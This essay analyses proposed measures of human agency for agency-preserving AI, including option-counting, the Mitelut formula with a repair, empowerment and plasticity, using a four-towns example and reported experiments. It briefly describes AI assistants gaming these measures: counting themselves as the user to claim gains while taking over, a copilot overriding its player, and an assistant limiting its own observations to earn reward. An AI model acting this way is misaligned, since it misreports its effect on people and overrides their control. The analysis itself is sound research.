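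Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical, offer no formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. They also ask whether a system has agency at all, while preserving agency requires comparing how much agency a person has. But changing the boundary can reverse that comparison too. Suppose the assistant's car can reach all four towns, and the assistant always drives the woman to the one she wants. If we draw the boundary around her alone, the road she sets out on no longer makes any difference. If we draw it around her and the assistant together, the pair can reach any town it wants with certainty, whereas she alone had a 0.5 chance. We could not determine which boundary to use by observing the journeys further.

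*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes instead to sort systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and reserves genuine agency for the highest. This would help distinguish agents from non-agents, but the woman presumably stays in the highest class however little she controls.

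Frame-dependence is also less of a problem than the objection implies. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but people can all measure it once they agree on a frame. Designers could likewise fix a boundary in advance and compare a person's agency before and after an AI acts. They should not leave that choice to the AI, because an assistant that counted itself as part of the woman could record a gain in her agency whenever it took over.

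Some of the disagreement is about words. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers use "agency" much more loosely than people who study human behaviour. It defines "functional agency" as requiring, among other things, that a system can generate actions towards an objective and represent how actions lead to outcomes. The woman can still do both while the assistant drives her to A, so an AI required to preserve only those abilities could go on driving. "Agency" may be shorthand for several such facts about a person. If so, people would still have to decide which ones an AI should protect, even if it could measure each of them accurately.

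### Could an idealised judge decide?

People settle conceptual questions by thinking about them, and a capable AI might be able to model that thinking. It could work out what the woman would conclude about her agency if she had all the facts, plenty of time and a calm mind. Enough computation would then answer questions that seemed conceptual. Carroll and colleagues connect this idea with the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer and with coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In their scheme, this idea amounts to privileged reward with an idealised self as the privileged version.

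This approach can distinguish Bob from Diana, which was impossible using the reward numbers. A well-informed Bob would probably refuse to become a conspiracy theorist, and a clear-headed Diana might welcome the nudge. The AI could also ask an idealised judge which boundary to use, or whether predictability matters.

This works only if reflection leads to one answer. If the woman's conclusion depends on the order in which she hears the arguments, there are several idealised versions of her, and the AI must choose among them. Someone also has to specify the idealisation. Firth's observer knows everything, while the philosopher Richard Brandt's is fully informed, impartial, calm and "otherwise normal", and the two might disagree. The AI can't ask the idealised judge which idealisation to use, because it has to choose one before it has a judge to ask.

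Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover such judgements from real people's feedback, because no known method removes people's biases at scale. That obstacle is technical, so we can set it aside when the AI already knows everything the person wants.

The approach must also assume that the idealised judge has authority over the actual woman. Suppose the judge concludes that she would be better off in B, and she sets out for A. An AI that always sides with the judge doesn't leave her free to act on what she wants. A defender could reply that a wise judge would want her to be able to make her own mistakes. In that case the judge is telling the AI to protect her agency, and the AI still needs a way to measure that agency.

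## Can agency be measured by the value of the options a person has?

Economists tried to measure something close to agency long before anyone wanted AI systems to protect it. They wanted to judge people's lives by the options open to them as well as by outcomes, so they had to say when one set of options offers more freedom than another. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut et al.) similarly defines agency by adding up the values of the goals available to a person, and its definition has some of the same problems as the older measures.

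*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), a survey of these measures, starts with Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society may have removed the job she preferred, civil engineering, from her options because it thought the work unsuitable for women (agenda manipulation). A village chieftain may have pressed her to want something else (preference manipulation), or an official may have made the choice for her (choice manipulation). The assistant in the four-towns example could do any of these by closing a road, changing the woman's wish with a remark at breakfast, or driving her to A whatever she does.

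Measures of option sets deal mainly with the first kind. They assume that once the options are fixed, the person chooses among them freely. Foster follows Amartya Sen in calling what these measures capture the opportunity aspect of freedom, as distinct from the process aspect, which is about how the choice comes about.

### Counting the options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus, meaning non-empty sets of options, if freedom of choice matters for its own sake. They proposed three axioms:

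- Anonymity: all menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, doesn't change how they compare.

Together, the axioms allow only one ranking, even though each looks harmless on its own. Pattanaik and Xu called this ranking the "naive principle of simply counting the number of available options".

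The four towns illustrate the proof. By anonymity, the menus {A} and {B} offer equal freedom. By independence, they remain equal when we add C to both, so {A, C} and {B, C} are equal. {C} and {D} are also equal by anonymity, and adding B to both shows that {B, C} and {B, D} are equal. So {A, C} and {B, D} offer equal freedom, although they have no town in common. Repeating these steps shows that any two menus of the same size offer equal freedom.

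By strict monotonicity, {A, B} offers more freedom than {A}. Adding C to both keeps the ranking the same, so {A, B, C} offers more freedom than {A, C}. In the same way, adding a town to a menu of any size increases freedom. To compare two menus of different sizes, we pick a part of the larger one that has as many towns as the smaller one. The larger menu offers more freedom than this part, and the part offers the same freedom as the smaller menu, so the larger menu offers more freedom than the smaller one.

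Foster weakened each axiom to test how much it contributes. If we require only that an extra option never reduces freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equal. If we also drop the half of independence that concerns removing options, we can count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of two, a choice between two towns offers as much freedom as a choice among four. All these rankings still depend only on the number of options, and Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom.

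Someone who rejects anonymity could instead rank menus by set inclusion, which places one menu above another only if it contains every option in the other and at least one more. Few people would dispute these rankings, but set inclusion leaves most pairs of menus unranked, including {A} and {B, C, D}.

Counting options has a different problem in the four-towns example. Under both LEAVE and REPAIR, the woman can reach any of the four towns, though not with certainty, so both actions score four, while DRIVE scores one. An assistant that counted options would not drive her to A, but it would also have no reason to repair the roads.

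Foster points out that we can also write the theorem as a sum, with 1 for each available option and 0 for each missing one. He suggests extending it to "fuzzy" menus, where an option can be partly on the menu. If we use a town's attainability as its degree of membership, LEAVE scores 2, DRIVE 1 and REPAIR 3.2. This fuzzy count is the simplest version of the 2023 definition.

### Options that nobody wants

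Sen objected to counting because it gives worthless options the same weight as good ones. If a flood makes D uninhabitable but leaves the road open, the woman still has four towns by this count. Three dreadful jobs count as much as three excellent ones. In his view, we can't judge how much freedom a menu offers without asking what the options are worth to the person. He discussed the measurement of freedom in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, a reply to Pattanaik and Xu and the other contributors to a special issue of the same journal.

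The objection is to anonymity. If worth matters, a menu containing only a good town offers more than a menu containing only a flooded one. But an option's worth can differ from person to person. Gustafsson's *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* offers a test that doesn't depend on one person's tastes. It argues that if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, a menu has some of that value whenever rational people could disagree about which option is best. Four ordinary towns pass this test, even if the woman is certain to choose A.

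Economists usually value a menu by the option in it that the person most prefers, which Foster calls the indirect utility approach. A flooded town then adds no value, as Sen wanted, but neither does any other town the woman wouldn't choose. On a day when she wants A, the three actions get the same scores as they do from an assistant that serves only her intent, so DRIVE ranks first.

Foster also considers using quantity and quality together. Under one such rule, freedom increases only if neither falls and at least one rises. REPAIR then ranks above LEAVE, because it leaves the same number of towns and improves her best result. DRIVE improves her best result but reduces the number of towns, so the rule does not rank it against either of the others. The rule agrees with common sense where it applies, but it doesn't settle this trade-off between quantity and quality, which is what makes agency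 hard to define.

### Flexibility

In 1979 the economist David Kreps gave a different reason to value options that a person may never choose. She may not yet know what she will want. Foster's Jill, for example, might not know whether she will prefer teaching or engineering. If she has to pick a menu of careers today and a career from that menu next year, a menu with both is worth more to her than a menu with only one.

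Kreps showed that this reasoning covers a wide range of preferences over menus. Suppose a person can rank all menus consistently, and her ranking meets two conditions. A larger menu is never worse than a smaller one that it contains, and if adding certain options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a still larger menu brings none either. Then we can describe her as choosing the menu M with the highest value of

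V(M) = Σₛ max u(x, s), taking the best x in M for each s,

where s is a possible future state of her tastes and u(x, s) is what option x would be worth to her in that state. The sum runs over all these states. The person may not think in these terms, but she ranks menus as if she did.

The economist Kenneth Arrow later assigned an explicit probability to each possible set of preferences. In the four-towns example, suppose the woman is equally likely to want each town, and a trip is worth 1 if it takes her where she wants to go and 0 otherwise. If she is certain to be able to reach every town on a menu, the menu is worth a quarter for each town. Valuing the options then amounts to counting them, a special case that Foster mentions. With uncertain roads, the value is the average attainability of the four towns, which is the fuzzy count divided by four. This gives 0.5 for LEAVE, 0.25 for DRIVE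 and 0.8 for REPAIR.

The agreement shows that the fuzzy count assumes the assistant has no idea which town the woman wants. An assistant that maximises the count acts exactly like one that serves her intent under that ignorance. In the learning-free setting, flexibility therefore gives an assistant that knows her destination no reason to keep the other roads open. Foster raises the same problem for Jill, asking why her other options would have any value if someone could predict her choice with certainty.

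The woman may be uncertain, and might keep a road open in case she changes her mind, even though the assistant can foresee that she won't. But if all she values is ending up where she will want to be, the assistant can secure that at no risk by closing the other roads.

The measure Foster calls effective freedom ranks menus without using probabilities. It ranks one menu at least as high as another only if the first is at least as good under every preference the person might have. REPAIR is better for the woman than LEAVE whichever town she might want, so it ranks higher. DRIVE is better than LEAVE if she wants A and worse if she wants any other town, so effective freedom leaves the two unranked. If we include every logically possible preference, the measure ranks menus by set inclusion, and if we include only the preference she has, it ranks them by indirect utility.

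Designers could therefore tell an assistant to keep considering preferences that it knows the person will never have. This would protect her other options even if the assistant knew everything about her. But the designers could no longer justify this as insurance, and they would have to decide which of these preferences should count.

### Capabilities

Sen's own answer is the capability approach. He uses "functionings" for the things a person can be or do, such as being well nourished or taking part in a community. A person's capability set contains the combinations of functionings they could achieve. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally hungry, but the one who fasts could eat. A measure of capabilities would capture this difference, which a measure of functionings alone would miss.

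Sen counts only functionings that people "value and have reason to value", in Foster's words. The words "have reason to value" matter when an AI can change what people want. If a remark at breakfast made the woman stop caring about B, she might still have reason to value being able to go there. Somebody must also judge what she has reason to value, and Sen has generally left that to public discussion.

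The philosopher Martha Nussbaum was more specific, proposing a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. She argued that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each. On her account, a surplus of one capability doesn't make up for a shortfall in another. An ordinary sum over goals has no such thresholds, so a large enough gain in one goal can make up for any loss in another.

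The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" view of people, in which their lives go well only to the extent that they actively choose and achieve what they have. Pettit (2001) tried to defend Sen against this charge in *Capability and Freedom*. The dispute matters for DRIVE because the woman reaches A without doing anything. Giving DRIVE no credit for that seems harsh, since people get many benefits, such as clean water, from others' work.

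Reducing a life to one number also conflicts with the capability approach. Foster says that a person's capability set may cover nutrition, knowledge and friendship, and that an adequate measure of her well-being has to reflect several such dimensions. Mitelut and his co-authors drew on Sen but used a single sum.

### The 2023 definition

Their measure, F, adds up a value f(g) for each goal g that is available to the person:

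F = Σ f(g).

A further function, K, updates F after an action. If f_new(g) is the value of goal g once the AI has acted, then

K = Σ f_new(g).

K by itself treats gains and losses alike, so an AI could take away one goal and make up for it by improving another. The preprint's agency-preserving version, K′, multiplies each new value by a weight:

K′ = Σ w(g) × f_new(g),

where w(g) is 1 if the goal's value did not fall and ζ (the Greek letter zeta) if it did. The purpose of ζ is to make the AI treat a loss differently from a gain.

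To compute these we have to choose f, and the simplest choice is attainability. F is then the fuzzy count, which is 2 before the assistant acts. It stays at 2 under LEAVE, falls to 1 under DRIVE and rises to 3.2 under REPAIR. This is enough to stop the assistant driving her, so in the basic example F ranks the actions sensibly without treating losses specially.

The definition also determines how one certain goal compares with four uncertain ones. Under F, being sure of reaching A is as good as having a one-in-four chance of reaching whichever of the four towns she tries for. Whether those two situations involve equal agency is debatable.

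Two more actions help test K′. The assistant could OFFER her a lift to A and leave the other roads as they are, so that she is certain to reach A and her chance of reaching each of the other towns stays at 0.5. Or it could NARROW her options by offering the lift and letting the other roads decay, so that she is certain to reach A but her chance of reaching each of the others drops to 0.25. The table gives the score of each action for three values of ζ.

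| Action | Attainability of A | of B, C and D | K | K′ with ζ = −2 | K′ with ζ = 0.5 | K′ with ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| REPAIR | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| OFFER | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| NARROW | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | −0.5 | 1.375 | 3.25 |
| DRIVE | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DRIVE scores 1 whatever ζ is. It reduces the attainability of three towns to zero, and ζ times zero is zero, so there is no penalty for making those towns completely unattainable. The score is the same if we treat a closed town as no longer an available goal and leave it out of the sum.

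NARROW scores 1 + 0.75ζ. With ζ = −2, its score is −0.5, which is lower than DRIVE's. An assistant that had to choose between damaging the three roads and closing them would close them. Any negative ζ has this effect, because the assistant loses points for whatever remains of a goal it has damaged and can avoid that loss by destroying the goal.

A ζ above 1 is no better. With ζ = 3, NARROW scores 3.25, which is slightly more than REPAIR and more than the 2.5 for offering the same lift and leaving the other roads alone. The assistant would score even higher by doing only a little damage. If it made A certain and lowered the others from 0.5 to 0.49, it would score 1 + 3 × 3 × 0.49 = 5.41.

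With ζ between 0 and 1, K′ never rewards damage in this way, and it ranks the five actions in a reasonable order. But the size of the penalty is odd. If ζ = 0.1, lowering one town's attainability from 0.5 to 0.49 reduces the town's term in the sum from 0.5 to 0.049, a drop of 0.451 for a barely noticeable loss. Closing the road completely after that reduces the sum by only another 0.049, compared with 0.49 under plain K. So once the assistant has done a little harm, it has only a tenth as much reason to stop as it would under K.

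These faults all come from multiplying the value that remains in a goal, when the penalty should apply to the value the person has lost. They don't depend on the towns or on having only four of them. The abstract of the 2024 version by Mitelut and colleagues still offers "a formal definition of agency-preserving AI-human interactions", but no longer describes the definition as the first. Any version that multiplies the remaining value of a damaged goal by a fixed ζ will have the same faults, as long as a completely lost goal has a value of zero.

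### Subtracting what the person loses

A simple repair is to keep the sum of new values and subtract a charge for each loss in proportion to its size:

K″ = Σ f_new(g) − λ × Σ max(0, f_old(g) − f_new(g)).

Here f_old(g) is the goal's value before the action, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much extra weight a loss gets. The term max(0, …) is the amount lost if the value fell and zero otherwise.

With λ = 1, REPAIR scores 3.2, OFFER 2.5, LEAVE 2, NARROW 1 and DRIVE −0.5. The order is the same for every λ ≥ 0. The penalty now grows with the size of the loss, so the assistant always has a reason to stop partway.

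λ also has a plain meaning. To make up for a loss in one goal, the assistant must produce gains elsewhere that are 1 + λ times as large. With λ = 1, it could close the road to D, a loss of 0.5, only if it raised the attainability of the other three towns by more than 1 in total, for instance from 0.5 to 0.85 each. With λ = 2 or more, even making all three certain would not give it a net gain. But if there were dozens of other towns to improve, their combined gains could again outweigh the loss of D. Someone who agrees with Nussbaum that certain capabilities must not fall below a threshold would need to add that as a separate limit.

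The repaired formula still depends on what counts as the old value. If a storm is about to wash away the road to B, the assistant might calculate the old value with the road as it is now or as it would be tomorrow. This problem of choosing a baseline affects every measure of preservation.

### Choosing the goals and their values

The repair changes how the formula treats losses but leaves f untouched, and f largely determines the result. So far each town has counted as one goal of equal worth. Suppose the list of goals instead names four places in A, such as the market and the library, and one place in each of the other towns. If the woman can walk to any of the four once she is in A, LEAVE gives her seven goals at 0.5 each, for a total of 3.5, while DRIVE gives her four certain goals, for a total of 4. Although the roads and her chances are the same as before, F now favours driving her to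 A over leaving the roads alone. With more than 12 places listed in A, it favours DRIVE over REPAIR as well.

Weighting each goal by its worth would reduce this problem, since several similar places in A could share the weight of a single place. But if the weights come from what the woman wants today, A gets a weight of 1 and the other towns get 0, and F becomes the intent-serving utility function it was supposed to correct. Equal weights avoid this, but then Sen's objection about flooded towns applies again.

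*ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that strengthen their users' long-term agency, recommends reporting agency preservation on several dimensions "rather than a single scalar score". Its core metrics cover whether users keep meaningful control over their goals and actions, understand their options, and maintain their own skills, and whether the AI supports their relationships instead of replacing them. It would judge a learning companion mainly on skills and over-reliance, and hold an emotional companion to stricter tests of dependency and effects on relationships.

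Several of these would detect changes that F misses when f is attainability on a single day. A woman whose assistant gives her a lift every morning may slowly forget how to find her own way, even though she can still reach every town while the assistant is there. Separate scores also make it harder to hide a loss in one area behind a gain in another. But sometimes one action will be better for her skills and another for her control. To choose between them, the assistant needs weights or limits, and its designers have to make the judgement that was hidden in the single total.

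The 2023 preprint defined agency as the ability to select goals for one's own well-being, so f should presumably reflect how much each goal would contribute to that well-being. This gives whoever sets f a lot of influence. Suppose town C has a casino, and the assistant's designers decide that going there is bad for the woman, so they give C a worth of −1 and each of the other towns 1. If they multiply worth by attainability, F under LEAVE is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the assistant closes the road to C, F rises to 1.5.

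The formula would thus give her a higher agency score because she can no longer go somewhere she might have chosen to go. Neither K′ nor the repaired version would count this as a loss, since the value of f for C has risen from −0.5 to 0. If the minimum worth of every goal were set at zero, closing the road would no longer raise her score, but it wouldn't lower it either. To protect her ability to make what others regard as a mistake, f must give reaching C some positive value even if going there would harm her, and f would then no longer measure only well-being.

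Mitelut and his co-authors wanted AI systems, not people, to evaluate effects on agency. If the assistant also set f, it would decide which of the woman's goals were good for her before measuring how free she was to pursue them.

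## Can agency be measured by how much a person's actions affect what happens?

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment, which requires neither a list of a person's goals nor a value for each one. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about later states of the world.

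### Influence in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2. In general, the uncertainty about X, called its entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

summed over the values x that X can take. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S, it is

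I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about S that remains once we know the action.

Suppose the woman with roads to four towns picks a road at random and the assistant chooses LEAVE. An observer who doesn't see her choice expects to find her at home with probability 0.5 and in each town with probability 0.125, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. An observer who sees which road she takes is unsure only whether she will get through, which is 1 bit. The mutual information between her choice and where she ends up is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

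This figure depends on how she chooses. If she always took the road to A, seeing her set out would tell the observer nothing new, and the mutual information would be zero. Engineers have the same difficulty with a telephone line, because the information it carries depends on what people send. They describe the line by its channel capacity, the most mutual information that any way of using it could achieve. Klyubin and his co-authors treated the world as a channel, with actions going in and later states coming out. In the form that Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give it in *AvE*, the empowerment of a state s is

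E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where the maximum covers every way of assigning probabilities to the actions. A can be a whole sequence of actions, fixed in advance, and S′ is the state after the last one.

When every road succeeds with the same probability p, an observer can tell which road the woman took if she arrives in a town, but learns nothing about her choice if she is still at home. The mutual information is therefore p × H(A). Since H(A) is at most 2 bits for four roads, the capacity, which is her empowerment, is 2p bits. The next table also includes OFFER and NARROW, the two extra actions used to test the 2023 definition. In both, the lift to A is optional. When the trip to A always succeeds and the trip to each other town succeeds with probability p, the capacity is log₂(1 + 3ᵖ).

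| Assistant's action | Attainability of A | of B, C and D | Sum of attainabilities | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| REPAIR | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| OFFER | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| NARROW | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.21 |
| DRIVE | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

DRIVE scores zero because the woman ends up in A whatever she does. If the assistant closed the other three roads but let her refuse the lift, she would have 1 bit of empowerment, because she could choose with certainty whether to go to A or stay at home. Empowerment therefore counts her ability to refuse, which the sum of attainabilities leaves out.

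But she also scores 1 bit under LEAVE, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would be indifferent between leaving four unreliable roads open and closing three of them while offering a dependable lift along the fourth. It would even prefer NARROW to LEAVE, although NARROW halves her chance of reaching three towns. Staying at home counts as an outcome like any other, so being able to do it reliably makes up for the lost towns.

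### Possible and actual behaviour

Channel capacity covers everything a person could do, including things she never will. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses effective empowerment, the mutual information under her actual behaviour. This is easier to estimate because an assistant can observe what people do but not what they might have done.

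In the four-towns example, effective empowerment is p × H(A), where the woman's habits now determine H(A). If she sets out for town A on seven days in ten and for each of the other towns on one day in ten, H(A) is about 1.36 bits. Her effective empowerment is then 0.68 bits under LEAVE and 1.09 bits under REPAIR.

The difference between the two measures is crucial in the learning-free setting. If the description of the state includes the woman's wish for the day, and she always acts on it, the state fully determines her action. H(A) and her effective empowerment are then both zero, whether the assistant leaves the roads alone, repairs them or drives her to destination A. Effective empowerment therefore gives an assistant that knows her wish no reason to prefer any of these actions, while the maximum still counts the roads she won't take.

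For a given p, effective empowerment is also, oddly, highest when she chooses her road at random, so an assistant could raise it by talking her out of having any preference.

### Early assistants

Researchers first built assistants on empowerment for nearly the opposite of the learning-free setting. They wanted to help someone whose goal the assistant didn't know, without having to guess it. Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

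R = R_original + c × E_human,

where c sets how much empowerment counts. In one experiment, a simulated person stood on a grid, boxed in by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The assistant estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that inferred the person's goal from a list of candidates, in 100 trials each.

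| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they left a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it and gave no further clue, so the assistants never corrected themselves. An assistant that maximised empowerment avoided this failure, but the person needed more than twice as many steps as with an assistant that knew the goal. In the learning-free setting the assistant does know the goal, so maximising empowerment would slow the person down without preventing any mistaken guesses.

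Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Each player shared the controls with an AI copilot that couldn't see the site. Players landed 17% of the time when the copilot was trained only on success at the game, and 33% when its training also included an empowerment bonus. They also rated their control of the lander higher with the bonus, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

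Computing empowerment during play was too slow, so the bonus was the variance in the lander's final position over ten random simulated flights. This variance can reflect noise rather than control. If one region of the sky had gusty winds, final positions there would vary widely even if the thrusters did nothing. When the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept the lander's options open by preventing it from landing.

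Myers and colleagues dropped the random simulations. Their assistant learns from experience to make two predictions of later states, only one of which uses the person's latest action. The gap between the predictions estimates how much the action mattered and serves as the assistant's reward. The assistant tries to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards over time, so it can accept less influence for the person now in exchange for more later.

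They tested this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with simulated people who imitated recorded human play. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
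| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one round, the assistant could have finished filling a nearly full pot. Instead, it followed the person's lead, waiting for them to put an onion in an empty pot and then adding one there too.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between influence and getting what one wants. Under their assumptions, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the person's average reward, where β measures how reliably she picks better actions and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some average reward. But the average is over all possible reward functions, treated as equally likely, and the proof also requires a long time horizon and a world where every state is reachable. Like the economists' value of flexibility, the result supports keeping options open for someone whose wishes are unknown. When an assistant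 knows exactly what the person wants, the result doesn't guarantee that high empowerment will help her get it.

Maximising a person's empowerment can conflict with goals that narrow their options, such as having a child. Maximising one person's empowerment can also reduce other people's influence, as Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found for bystanders in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

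### Language models

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block that is right at first and then builds on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to stop before that point.

The method takes finished programs, picks a random point in each, and uses a language model to estimate how probable the following text is. It then selects the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to suggest only that stretch, so it fills in the routine parts and leaves the programmer to write what the model couldn't predict.

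The method is linked to empowerment because the mutual information between a person's next piece of text and the later program can't exceed the entropy of that piece. Text that is easy to predict therefore gives its writer little influence. But a variable's name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does, so the method finds places where the programmer is unpredictable, only some of which are real decisions.

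In simulations, another language model acted as the programmer on 554 competition problems. Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on stretches chosen without regard to predictability. Eighteen people then tried both the Empower assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, or word fragments.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
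|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants benefited from getting fewer unwanted suggestions and having less to undo, but neither preference nor acceptance measures control over the finished program. The human study also didn't compare the assistant with one trained to be brief in another way, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from stopping at decision points.

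In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner measured the influence of AI agents rather than people. Their estimator, EELMA, estimates an agent's "effective empowerment" from records of what it read and did, without needing a list of goals. On three of four kinds of web-browsing task, agents with higher effective empowerment earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Across all the web tasks combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

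One test used a website where the agent had to find a password before it could do its job. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.112. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error, but the gap between the two was clear. The estimator detected the gain in access even though nobody had specified that passwords mattered. A similar tool might flag moments when a person gains or loses access to something, if it can observe that person's actions.

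### Worthless options and human mistakes

In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes a person can reach. It therefore ranks menus exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting options does, and Sen's objection to that rule applies to empowerment too. If D is flooded but its road is still open, the woman's empowerment stays at 1 bit. Song and colleagues make the same point about pay negotiations, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

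Adding more outcomes always increases empowerment. If she can reach each of n towns with probability p, her empowerment is p × log₂ n. Ten towns at 0.5 give 1.66 bits, slightly more than the 1.6 bits from repairing all four of the original roads, even if the ten don't include A or anywhere else she has ever wanted to go. Each extra town adds less than the one before. If she is certain to reach any town she chooses, going from one town to two adds a whole bit, while going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.014. But there is no number of options at which the assistant should stop adding more.

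Empowerment also doesn't account for human error. If the assistant took down every signpost, the woman's empowerment would not change, because each road would still lead to the same town as before. But she would reach the town she wants only by luck. Similarly, a panel of 1,000 unlabelled switches, each with its own effect, gives anyone standing in front of it almost 10 bits of empowerment. Effective empowerment doesn't solve this problem, because someone who flips switches at random gets the same amount.

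### Horizons and states

Du and colleagues let the designer choose the time horizon. Suppose the woman can try again every day until she gets through, and the horizon is the number of days she has. Her empowerment after T days is 2 × (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) bits. Over one day, REPAIR scores 1.6 bits and LEAVE scores 1. The scores are 1.92 and 1.5 over two days, and 2.00 and 1.98 over a week. With a long horizon, mending the roads would add almost nothing to her score, although it would cut her average wait from 2 days to 1.25. With a short horizon, the score leaves out any loss that takes effect later.

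The result also depends on which outcomes count as different. Suppose A now has eight places within walking distance of one another, and the other towns have one each. The rows of the next table differ only in how the outcomes are described, while the roads and her abilities stay the same.

| States that the model distinguishes | LEAVE | REPAIR | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
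| Home and four towns | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Home and eleven places | 1.73 | 2.77 | 3 |

In the first row, nothing she does changes her chance of being away. In the third, being driven to A lets her reach whichever of eight places she chooses with certainty, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while the repaired roads give her an 80% chance of reaching whichever of eleven places she chooses. The best action under the finest description is the worst under the middle one.

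Song and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, the smaller models repeatedly made up invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. EELMA counted this variety as influence, so the smaller models scored higher, although all the models passed only 3–7% of the tasks. In a test on a copy of Reddit, one model went to outside sites in 40% of its attempts, which also inflated its score.

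EELMA can ignore mere differences in wording because it places descriptions with similar meanings close together. When Song and colleagues reworded the descriptions in two simple games, EELMA's typical errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for a method that treated every new sentence as a new state. But two error messages can also differ in meaning, and they are equivalent only to someone who wanted the task done.

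Designers therefore have to judge which differences matter to people when they decide which outcomes to merge. Empowerment doesn't require a list of goals, but choosing the states takes some of the same judgement as writing one. Leaving that choice to the assistant would be risky. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might do so to earn reward without helping.

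### Plasticity

The world also affects what a person does. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the amount of information that flows from what it observes to what it does, so an agent that always takes the same action has zero plasticity.

To separate the two directions, they build on a quantity called directed information. For two sequences X and Y of length n, it is

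I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁),

summed over the steps i = 1 to n. Each term measures how much X so far reveals about the next Y, beyond what earlier Ys already revealed. Empowerment is the flow from actions to observations and plasticity the flow from observations to actions. It follows that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it. If two people play poker, each one's moves are what the other observes, so Alice's empowerment over Bob is Bob's plasticity towards Alice.

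Abel and colleagues prove that the sum of the two quantities over the same stretch of time has an upper limit, set by the number of possible actions and observations. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new from it.

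The mirror relationship between plasticity and empowerment also confirms the odd result about predictable people. If what a person has seen fully determines her actions, she can have high plasticity, but her effective empowerment is zero.

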